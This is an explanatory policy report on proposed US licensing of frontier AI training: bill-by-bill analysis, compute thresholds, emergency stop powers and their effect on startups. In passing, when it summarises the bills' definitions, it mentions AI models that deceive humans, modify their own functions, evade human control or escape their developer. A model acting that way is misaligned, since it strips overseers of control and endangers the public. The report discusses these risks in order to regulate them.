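# Federal licensing of frontier AI training and its effect on new private developers

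## What a federal license for frontier AI would be

A federal license for frontier AI would be permission from the US government that a developer must have before it can legally train, use or release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time. Members of Congress have proposed versions of the idea since 2023, but none has become law, and as of early December 2026 no such license is in force. The usual aim is to catch dangerous models early. But officials could also refuse permission, so a license would give the government a say over which companies build frontier models.

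### How developers train a frontier model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, that determine what the model produces in response to a given input. The developer starts with near-random parameters and has computers adjust them a little at a time, using enormous amounts of text and other data, so that the model's predictions improve. This computation is called a training run. Developers usually then train the model further on narrower material. They adjust the parameters using examples of the behavior they want (fine-tuning), or using scores that a program or a person gives the model's work on set tasks (reinforcement learning).

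Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill on the largest developers from Rep. Trahan's office, sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need over 3,000 years to reach 10^26, while ten thousand such chips would need just under four months.

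Compute measures the effort put into training a model and is a poor direct measure of danger. Two runs of the same size can yield models of quite different ability, because training methods improve. Regulators still like it for practical reasons. A very large run needs thousands of specialized chips, a data center to hold them and a great deal of electricity, so few companies can afford one, and chip sellers, cloud providers and utilities are all likely to notice it. A developer also knows roughly how big a run will be before starting it, so a law can impose duties at the planning stage. Control is much harder after the run, because the finished parameters fit on ordinary storage and anyone who holds a copy can make another. The run is therefore the last point at which refusing a license can keep the model from existing. It is a less precise point of control than it once was, since developers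 now put more of their compute into the later stages, which makes it harder to say where a run begins and ends.

### A license and its alternatives

Congress has several other tools for controlling AI developers. For a company about to begin, they differ mainly in whether it must wait for the government's answer.

| Instrument | How it works | May the company start before the government answers? |
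|---|---|---|
| License | The developer applies for permission, and an official grants or refuses it | No |
| Registration | The developer files its name and some facts about its models or training runs | Yes, once it has filed, because officials have nothing to decide |
| Reporting | The developer tells an agency about incidents, test results or plans | Yes |
| Outside audit | An independent organization checks the developer's safety controls | Yes, unless the law makes a passed audit a condition of starting |
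| Emergency order | The government finds a danger and orders the developer to stop or restrict a model | Yes, until an order arrives |
| Liability | A court makes the developer pay for harm that its model caused | Yes, and no official reviews the model beforehand |
| Ban | The law forbids the act | No, and no application can change that |

Proposals use "license" and "registration" loosely. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an archived copy of an outline by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, would have companies "register with an independent oversight body" and in the next sentence lists conditions for a license. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, also defines "license" broadly enough to include registrations and charters. A safer test is whether a bill lets an official say no. If the agency can reject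 a registration, or delay it while the company waits, the company effectively needs a license.

The same criterion applies to mandatory testing. A 2025 bill from the same two senators would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the government for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This requirement would amount to a license if officials could block a release after a bad result. If developers only had to submit the model and wait for the tests to finish, it would be a fixed delay they could plan around.

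Reporting duties are milder than a license because a developer can meet them without asking for permission. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a June 2026 House draft that would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government.

States have gone furthest on audits. Illinois's legislature passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026). At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than developers. Rep. Trahan's office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would license these verification organizations, that each very large developer would have to retain one, and that an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would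 have 72 hours to refer the matter for a possible emergency order. A developer could begin training without waiting for government approval. It might still have to wait for an auditor if only a handful held licenses and the existing companies had hired them all, which a drafter would want to check.

Emergency orders are the only tool here with a recent federal example, or something close to one. On June 12, 2026, the government sent Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two models it had already released. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company switched both models off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic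 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by July 1, still without an explanation.

Export control law also has licenses, but they cover the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, and nobody needed one to build the two models. The episode does show that the government can already take a frontier model off the market within hours if the model has foreign users. A large company can survive a few weeks off the market, but a new entrant (a company that wants to start building frontier models) might have only one product.

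Two pending bills would let the government stop models directly, rather than through export law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment (making it available outside the company) or internal use on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Under either bill, a model could continue unless the government found something wrong and intervened.

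Liability leaves even more to the developer, who decides alone whether a model is safe enough and pays damages later if that decision was bad. It works best against companies with substantial assets. A startup that has spent its investors' money on chips may have little left to compensate victims.

A ban can gradually become a licensing system. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit systems beyond a certain level of ability. It would also pause advanced development below that level until a new federal body sets up review processes, according to ExecutiveGov. Once the reviews began, companies might well have to apply for permission.

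### Screening developers or limiting their number

If the federal government built frontier models itself, or merged the leading companies' efforts into one national project, a few researchers who declined to join could still found a company, raise money, rent chips from a cloud provider and train a rival model. Officials could follow the company's work through registration, reporting and audits, but those requirements would not stop it. An emergency order would require a finding of danger, and a careful company might never give officials grounds for that finding. A ban would stop the company, but Congress would have to exempt the government's own program.

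A license would let officials refuse a new developer. They could also take a very long time to decide, which could have the same effect, since a startup has to pay its staff and keep its investors while it waits. It is less clear whether a license could keep a new company from rivaling a government program. That depends largely on what Congress wrote the license to do.

A license can screen out unsafe developers, or it can limit the number of developers. Driver's licenses work the first way, since the state gives one to everyone who passes, with no limit on the number. New York City uses taxi medallions to limit the number of cabs, so even a flawless driver may be unable to get one because the city has already issued as many as it intends to.

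The Blumenthal–Hawley outline is a screening design. It requires risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and it doesn't cap the number of licensees. It also asks for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, to keep the industry from capturing the agency. A license like this would do little to protect a government program from competition, because a well-funded rival with competent safety staff would meet the conditions and the agency would have to license it. If officials refused because the country already had a national project and didn't need another, the applicant could argue in court that the statute didn't allow refusal on that ground, and would probably have a good case.

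A license meant to limit the number of developers needs different provisions. The statute has to set the cap or give the agency a standard, such as "national need", that lets it turn away a qualified applicant. It also has to specify how the agency chooses among qualified applicants, whether by auction, order of arrival or comparison on the merits, and how it treats incumbents, the companies already building frontier models when the requirement begins. None of these provisions makes anyone safer by itself. If Congress gave the available licenses to the incumbents, there would be few developers but no assurance that any of them was careful.

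In practice, a license meant to screen developers can also be used to limit their number, and a drafter should worry about this more than about an open cap. If the standard is vague ("consistent with the public interest", say) or the decision has no deadline, officials can limit the number of developers even though Congress never chose to. Some supporters of a single national project might welcome that. A drafter who wants only a safety check should define the grounds for refusal narrowly and set a deadline for the decision.

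### The position in December 2026

Current federal policy on new models is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides, based on these tests, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help to choose those partners.

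The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limit applies only to that section, and Congress could still create a license. It also did not stop the Commerce Department from sending Anthropic its directive ten days later.

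The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a voluntary scheme may leave gaps because major developers may decline to join, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Outsiders have had trouble judging whether these gaps exist. More than a month after the 60 days ran out, an advocacy coalition was still asking the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

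The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Trump signed the two-page document with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls that monitor a model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding, and it acknowledges that Congress or regulators may eventually want to codify the measures. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no government auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Companies that didn't sign have made no commitments under the accord and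 have no seat at the regular meetings where the signatories plan to work out standards, which could end up in a later statute.

An administration task force is now following up on the accord. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). By the middle of the month, it had started work with a 120-day deadline and told the labs to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Most recently, on December 3, officials met the signatories and agreed on dates with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives December 31, 2026 for forming the internal team and hiring the external auditor, and January 31, 2027 for minimum internal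 standards. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by January 31. The announcement does not require companies to ask permission before training or releasing a model.

Congress could change this, though probably not quickly. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act. The changes it lists would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, but they don't include a permission requirement. Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).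 On those numbers, Democrats are 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate, so a licensing law in the next two years would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

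## What the bills since 2023 would require permission for

Only a few federal AI bills since 2023 would make a developer wait for permission, while most would let it proceed first and deal with the government afterward. News reports have described both kinds as approval or licensing schemes, so anyone borrowing from a bill should check which act it prohibits and what would make that act legal again.

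A bill can require permission to train a model, to deploy it, to use it inside the company that built it before any deployment, or to be in the business at all. Founders who need a license only for deployment can raise money, hire staff and train a model before they face a regulator. A charter is permission to operate in a field, like the one a bank needs, and they would have to get it before doing any of those things.

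### Permission to be in the business

The outline that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 would license companies. According to AGORA's copy, a company would need a license to develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (the outline's example is GPT-4) or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The second group has little to do with the frontier. A ten-person firm with a small facial recognition model would need a license, and might find the conditions harder to meet than OpenAI would. The outline sets no compute threshold or fines, but it would let the oversight body audit applicants and let people sue over privacy violations and other harms.

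It also leaves the timing unclear. A company "developing" a model has presumably already started, so the senators may have meant to license existing developers rather than make founders apply before starting. A bill would have to settle this. Founders who had to apply first could write a risk management plan, but an auditor couldn't learn much from it because nobody would have used it yet.

The Sanders–Casar bill of September 23, 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is stricter. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). By that description, a company that built a model and never sold it would still need a charter, and a cloud provider that only resold other companies' models might need one too.

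This charter is different from the ordinary corporate charter that makes a company a legal entity, but the two are easy to confuse because the bill's penalties include a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains the phrase as a legal action that would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. A company that lost only its AI charter could presumably still make other products.

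The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large frontier developers to register, though its wording resembles a charter requirement. A large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The statement lists the company's names, offices, contacts and main owners. This is registration because the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who receives the statement, has no stated power to reject it. The fee has to cover the cost of running the register, and a developer that fails to file owes $10,000 a day.

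Many new companies would not have to register. A developer counts as large only if, together with its affiliates, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A startup that spent $3 billion of its investors' money on training but sold almost nothing would not count as large. A new subsidiary of a big technology company might, because its parent's sales are included. Once a developer meets both thresholds, it has at least 90 days before it must file.

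### Permission to train

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that would have required developers to get a permit before training or deploying the AI systems of greatest concern. A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would have granted the permits. No member of Congress introduced the bill. The two Senate bills that followed, one in 2024 and one in 2025, would have let developers start a training run without permission.

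Both bills would still impose duties during training. S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have set standards for cybersecurity and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Mitt Romney introduced it with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Hawley and Blumenthal, would cover a developer as soon as it takes steps toward a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to join an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, training data or parameters on request. A startup that ignored these duties would break the law, but it would not need an official's approval for its training run.

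The Sanders and Casar bill would immediately impose a pause on everyone, which Stan reports would end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. On this account, the pause has no end date, and its length would depend on the executive branch. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or delaying the rules.

Incumbents would enter a pause of this kind with finished models. The sponsors describe a pause on development, and if the bill leaves existing products on sale, incumbents could keep earning money from them throughout. A new entrant without a finished model would have nothing to sell and no legal way to train one at that scale.

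The bill defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to Stan. That is a tenth of the figure in both Senate bills and the FRONTIER Act. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach it in under twelve days. The number and the charter come from Stan's account of the bill and its section-by-section summary. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar's first announcement in early September, includes neither. A drafter should take the definitions from the statutory text, not the summaries.

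After the pause, a company would need more than a charter. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says the department's rules would require firms to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. That description doesn't specify whether the department must approve the plan or only receive it. If approval isn't required, a chartered company could start training once it had filed its plan. If it is, the company would need permission to exist as an AI developer, to train and to release.

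The bill bans systems with what it calls precursor characteristics of superintelligence, whatever permission a company holds. Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The deception category is broad, since almost any capable chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one. Unless the text or the department narrowed it, the ban could cover models that an applicant considered ordinary, and the applicant might not find out until it had paid for the training.

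The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. They first described it as AI that can match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". By September 23 their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. The later wording would leave licensed companies more room, because a system that only matched people at many kinds of work would no longer meet the first part of the definition.

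### Permission to deploy

S. 5616 comes closest to a conventional product review. Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to test it using an evaluation from a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, notify the office in writing and submit the results. The official in charge could then open a review, which had to end within 90 days after the office accepted the notice. If the review found insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, the official could prohibit deployment but would have to explain why. The developer could then request another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and either had to be decided within 90 days.

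The U.S. Senate text does not require the developer to wait for the result. Section 9 bars deployment only of a model that the official has already prohibited, so a developer could have sent its notice on Monday and released the model on Tuesday. If the model ran on the company's own computers, a later prohibition could still have taken it off the market. But it would have come too late for an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run or modify it.

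The bill did allow the Secretary of Commerce to set timelines by regulation, which might have created a waiting period. But the 90 days start only when the office accepts the notice, and the office has no deadline for accepting it. Slow acceptance does little harm while the developer is free to release its model anyway. If the developer had to wait, officials could hold the model back by not accepting the notice. A drafter who wants a waiting period should put it in the statute and start it on the day the developer files.

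S. 5616 also declares, as the sense of Congress, that new requirements should not bar new entrants. This declaration has no legal force of its own, though a court might consult it when interpreting an unclear provision.

Section 4 of S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, would prohibit deployment only by a developer that has failed to take part in the Energy Department's program or to provide the materials requested. The department would test models, partly in secret, and give each participant a formal report on the risks. It would set no pass mark, so a developer could get an alarming report and release the model the next day without violating section 4. The bill is therefore weaker than reports about it suggested, which presented it as requiring federal approval, or at least compulsory testing, before release.

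The department would still have some leverage. The bill doesn't define "participate", so officials could argue that a company was still participating until the tests had finished and couldn't deploy before then. They could also keep requesting information. A company would have a decent argument against an indefinite hold, because the bill limits requests to materials necessary for the program, but a startup might run out of money before a court agreed. The bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, whereas S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act set maximums. Congress could remove most of this uncertainty by adding one sentence specifying that a developer complies once it has delivered a listed set of materials.

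S. 2938 could, however, lead to a license. The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan, based on the test results, that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a licensing body straight away, but two years later they proposed to gather evidence first, in a program that would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testing models first should give the agency a better idea of what a license applicant ought to prove.

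The House bills wouldn't make a developer wait either. The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require a developer to publish a report on a new model before or when it deploys the model, and the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, keeps that timing. The report would cover the model's intended use, restrictions and risk assessments. Regulators would get it no earlier than the public, except that under the FRONTIER Act, a developer whose deployment was confidential for security reasons would send the report to Commerce instead of publishing it.

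The Sanders–Casar bill would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, according to Roll Call and an Associated Press account in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Of the introduced bills described here, it is the only one that would clearly make a developer wait for a federal decision.

### Internal use

Both Senate bills define deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore train a very large model, keep it in-house and use it to write software, run experiments or design the next model without deploying it. S. 5616 would have covered only models accessible to users in the United States, so it might not have applied at all to a model used only in-house, unless the company's own employees counted as users. Under S. 2938, the company would have to join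 the testing program, but the ban on deployment would not restrict internal use.

This is a large gap if the license is meant to keep private companies from rivaling a government program. A company can become a rival well before it has customers. If its model speeds up research, the company gains most of that advantage by using the model internally, and a deployment license comes too late to prevent it. The gap matters less if the license is meant only to protect the public from unsafe products, although a model can also cause harm if it escapes its developer's control or somebody steals its parameters.

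The FRONTIER Act deals more with what happens inside a company. Large developers would have to send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule. Independent auditors of the very largest developers would also have to assess internal use. None of this requires permission, and a company with little revenue would not have to submit the summaries or be audited. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, including theft of the model's parameters or loss of control of the model, usually within 72 hours.

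A charter covers internal use more simply, because a company can't legally build the model without one. The department Sanders and Casar propose would also monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", in their words, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Of the introduced bills covered here, only this one would require a founder to get the government's permission for private research on an advanced model with no product in mind.

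### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Act controlled | Trigger (who or what it covers) | Deciding body | What the developer must show or do | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley outline, 2023 (AGORA) | Being in the business | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations | Independent oversight body | Programs for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting | No amounts given | Outline only |
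| Center for AI Policy model bill, 2024 | Training and deployment | Systems of greatest concern | New federal agency | That it meets the permit conditions | Civil and criminal | Never introduced |
| S. 5616, 2024 | Deployment | More than 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or built for weapons-related or cyber output | Commerce Department | Test results and, if reviewed, sufficient safeguards | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model | Expired in January 2025 |
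| S. 2938, 2025 | Deployment | More than 10^26 operations | Energy Department, which tests but doesn't approve | That it has taken part and supplied information | At least $1 million a day | In Senate committee |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 (Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*) | None needs permission | More than $500 million in revenue for the main duties | None; Commerce licenses the auditors | Safety framework, audits and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft |
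| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None needs permission; Commerce can stop training, deployment or internal use | More than 10^26 operations, with added duties for larger developers | Commerce Department | Disclosure statement and fee if large; for an order, Commerce must show the danger | $10,000 a day for not registering; up to $10 million a day for defying an order | In House committees; Trahan is revising it |
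| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 (Stan) | Being in the business, training and deployment | 10^25 operations or more | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Charter, development plan and final approval | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Introduced |

### Prior permission and a power to stop

Licensing and emergency orders can address the same danger in the same model, but only licensing requires a company to wait for officials' approval before it starts.

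The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are the most detailed version of a power to stop, and they require an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

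According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

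These are much better terms than Anthropic got in June. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials who cited another reason, such as an ordinary export control concern, could argue that they may still use export law.

Suppose a dozen researchers leave an established lab in 2028, found a company and raise enough money for one very large training run. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, they would need a charter before building anything at that scale. They would have no model to test, so they would have to persuade officials with their plans and reputations. Their investors would have to either commit money before officials decided on the charter or wait for the decision.

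Under the FRONTIER Act, the same researchers could begin the run as soon as they had the chips. Starting it would make them a frontier developer. They would have to publish a report when they released the model and report to the government if something went badly wrong. Heavier duties would apply only after they had both spent $1 billion and earned $50 million. Commerce could stop them if it could show that their model was dangerous, but not simply to limit the number of developers. It would also have trouble making any finding about a model that didn't exist yet.

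A license with broad enough grounds for refusal could be used to protect a government program from a careful new developer, but a power to stop drafted like this one could not. That difference matters more than the compute threshold, which can be the same in both.

A power to issue stop orders can also hurt a newcomer. A provisional order followed directly by a final one could last 135 days, long enough to put a startup with one product out of business. A licensed company can show investors proof that the government has reviewed and allowed its plan. A startup under the FRONTIER Act can't offer that assurance, because Commerce doesn't give opinions on models before release. Some founders might prefer a quick license to this uncertainty, although Congress would find speed the hardest part to guarantee.

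S. 5616 lies between the two. The government would have reviewed models near the time of release, but a model would have stayed legal unless officials acted. A drafter could achieve nearly the same result with a license that takes effect automatically if the agency hasn't refused it within 90 days. The developer would wait at most 90 days, and officials who wanted to keep the developer out would have to refuse openly and give a reason a court could examine.

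Other proposals are less settled. Senators have discussed a power to block releases, which would work as a deployment license only if developers had to hold their models back until officials decided whether to use it. A bill for an AI Safety Board includes 45 days of access to models, and whether it would require permission depends on whether the board could refuse a release at the end. Politico has reported that Anthropic was promoting a bill. That is a reason for drafters to read the bill's size thresholds and transition rules closely before borrowing from it, though an incumbent's support doesn't prove that a bill would hurt newcomers.

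### Prospects in the new Congress

Any pending bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when the current two-year term ends, will expire. S. 5616 expired this way about two weeks after Romney introduced it. S. 2938 has never left committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on July 23, the day it was introduced. Sponsors can reintroduce an expired bill in January under a new number, and they often change the text.

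The Los Angeles Times reported that the Sanders–Casar bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won control in the November election, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. But most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. Trump could also veto the bill. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

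Supporters of strict rules are also divided. In Roll Call, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Even a Democratic House might not pass the bill as written. The bill may have more influence if other bills adopt its provisions, and a pre-deployment approval requirement would be easier to add to another bill than a new cabinet department.

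The FRONTIER Act has a better chance because it already has support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it, and its original sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats. His office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that a bipartisan group of ten House members has since urged the leadership to move faster on pending AI oversight bills.

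The bill had already become stricter between June and July. The sponsors' summary of the June draft lists no emergency orders. The draft also gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while the July bill allows 72 hours. Trahan's revisions, reported on November 19, would make the bill stricter again without requiring anyone to ask permission. Requiring permission would probably drive away some of the bill's Republican sponsors, whom Trahan would need more for a Senate vote or a veto override than for passage in the House.

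The June draft would have overridden any state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models for three years, so a state license for training would clearly have been invalid. The narrower July bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. A state license might survive under that bill, although developers would argue that its conditions were in effect auditing requirements. A company could then need a license from California but not from the federal government. Drafters who want a single national rule should say expressly whether states may license frontier models.

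A federal license seems more likely to arrive in stages than in a single bill. S. 2938, for example, would make testing compulsory first and call for recommendations on licensing afterwards. If Congress enacted it in mid-2027, the Energy Department's plan would be due in mid-2028, about six months before a new president takes office.

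## How to decide which training runs need a license

Developers need to be able to work out before a training run begins whether it requires a license. The trigger, which is the legal test for who must apply, can use the developer's plan for the run, including the number of chips, the quantity of data and the budget. At that stage there is no model to test, and a new company may have no sales for officials to examine.

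*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. This compromise is harder for a license to train, because the measurement must also be available before training begins.

The pending bills are a little imprecise about when a training run is covered. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, covers a developer that takes steps to start a run, but it defines the system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which no system can be before the run. A court would probably reconcile the two clauses, but a licensing statute with heavy penalties shouldn't rely on that. The statute can refer instead to the compute that a developer plans to use. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, applied its reporting duties to companies "demonstrating an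 intent to develop" a covered model, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

### Training compute

The usual estimate of the number of operations in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, is C = 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computers do about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. N includes only active parameters because many large models use a fraction of their parameters on any one token.

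| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 300 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 300 billion | 60 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A founder can do this calculation months before buying any chips. The last run in the table is only 8 percent over the higher threshold, so cutting the data from 60 trillion tokens to 55 trillion would bring it just under. Any sharp threshold gives developers a reason to do this, and a drafter should expect some runs to finish just below the limit, for example at 9.9 × 10^25.

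The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Biden's 2023 order set the threshold at 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the most capable models of the time had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, so 10^26 marked a step into unfamiliar territory rather than a known danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research has found models above 10^26 to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

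A licensing threshold of 10^25 operations would give an agency much more work than one of 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both are 90 percent intervals). It also forecasts that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow faster each year. These forecasts assume that developers will divide the projected supply of computing power among models as they did from 2017 to 2023, so they could be well off if developers now divide it differently. The median estimates are probably too low because the underlying database includes only notable models. Some of the models will be foreign, but even with a 10^26 threshold, a US licensing office might be handling dozens of applications a year by 2028.

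The case for using compute to decide which training runs need a license depends on the link between compute and a model's abilities. Caputo (2025) notes that scaling laws, the observed relationships between a run's inputs and its results, let regulators roughly predict what a run will produce. Caputo also sees growing evidence that progress no longer comes mainly from larger pretraining runs, which would make such predictions less reliable.

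An agency can still use compute to decide who has to apply for a license, but it should not use compute to decide who gets one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting only developers who submit to oversight train systems above a risky level of compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and argues against feeding it directly into high-stakes decisions. An agency would make that mistake if it refused an applicant simply because its training run was very large.

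### What the formula leaves out

C = 6ND covers pretraining, and developers now do a good deal of computing at other stages.

In reinforcement learning, a model must generate attempts at a task before it can be trained on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the 100-billion-parameter model in the table generated 10 trillion tokens and was trained on all of them, this would add roughly 8 × 10^24 operations and bring its total to 2 × 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who put everything after pretraining at 10 to 20 percent of total training compute in mid-2025, and many expected the share to rise.

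Those percentages matter near the threshold. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pretraining would finish at almost exactly 10^26 if later stages made up 10 percent of the total, and at about 1.1 × 10^26 if they made up 20 percent. The developer might not decide how large to make the later stages until it saw how pretraining went. A statute could require developers to keep a running total and get a license before that total passes the threshold, but a startup could then be left with a half-finished model while officials considered its application. The law should let a developer apply early, based on its expected total.

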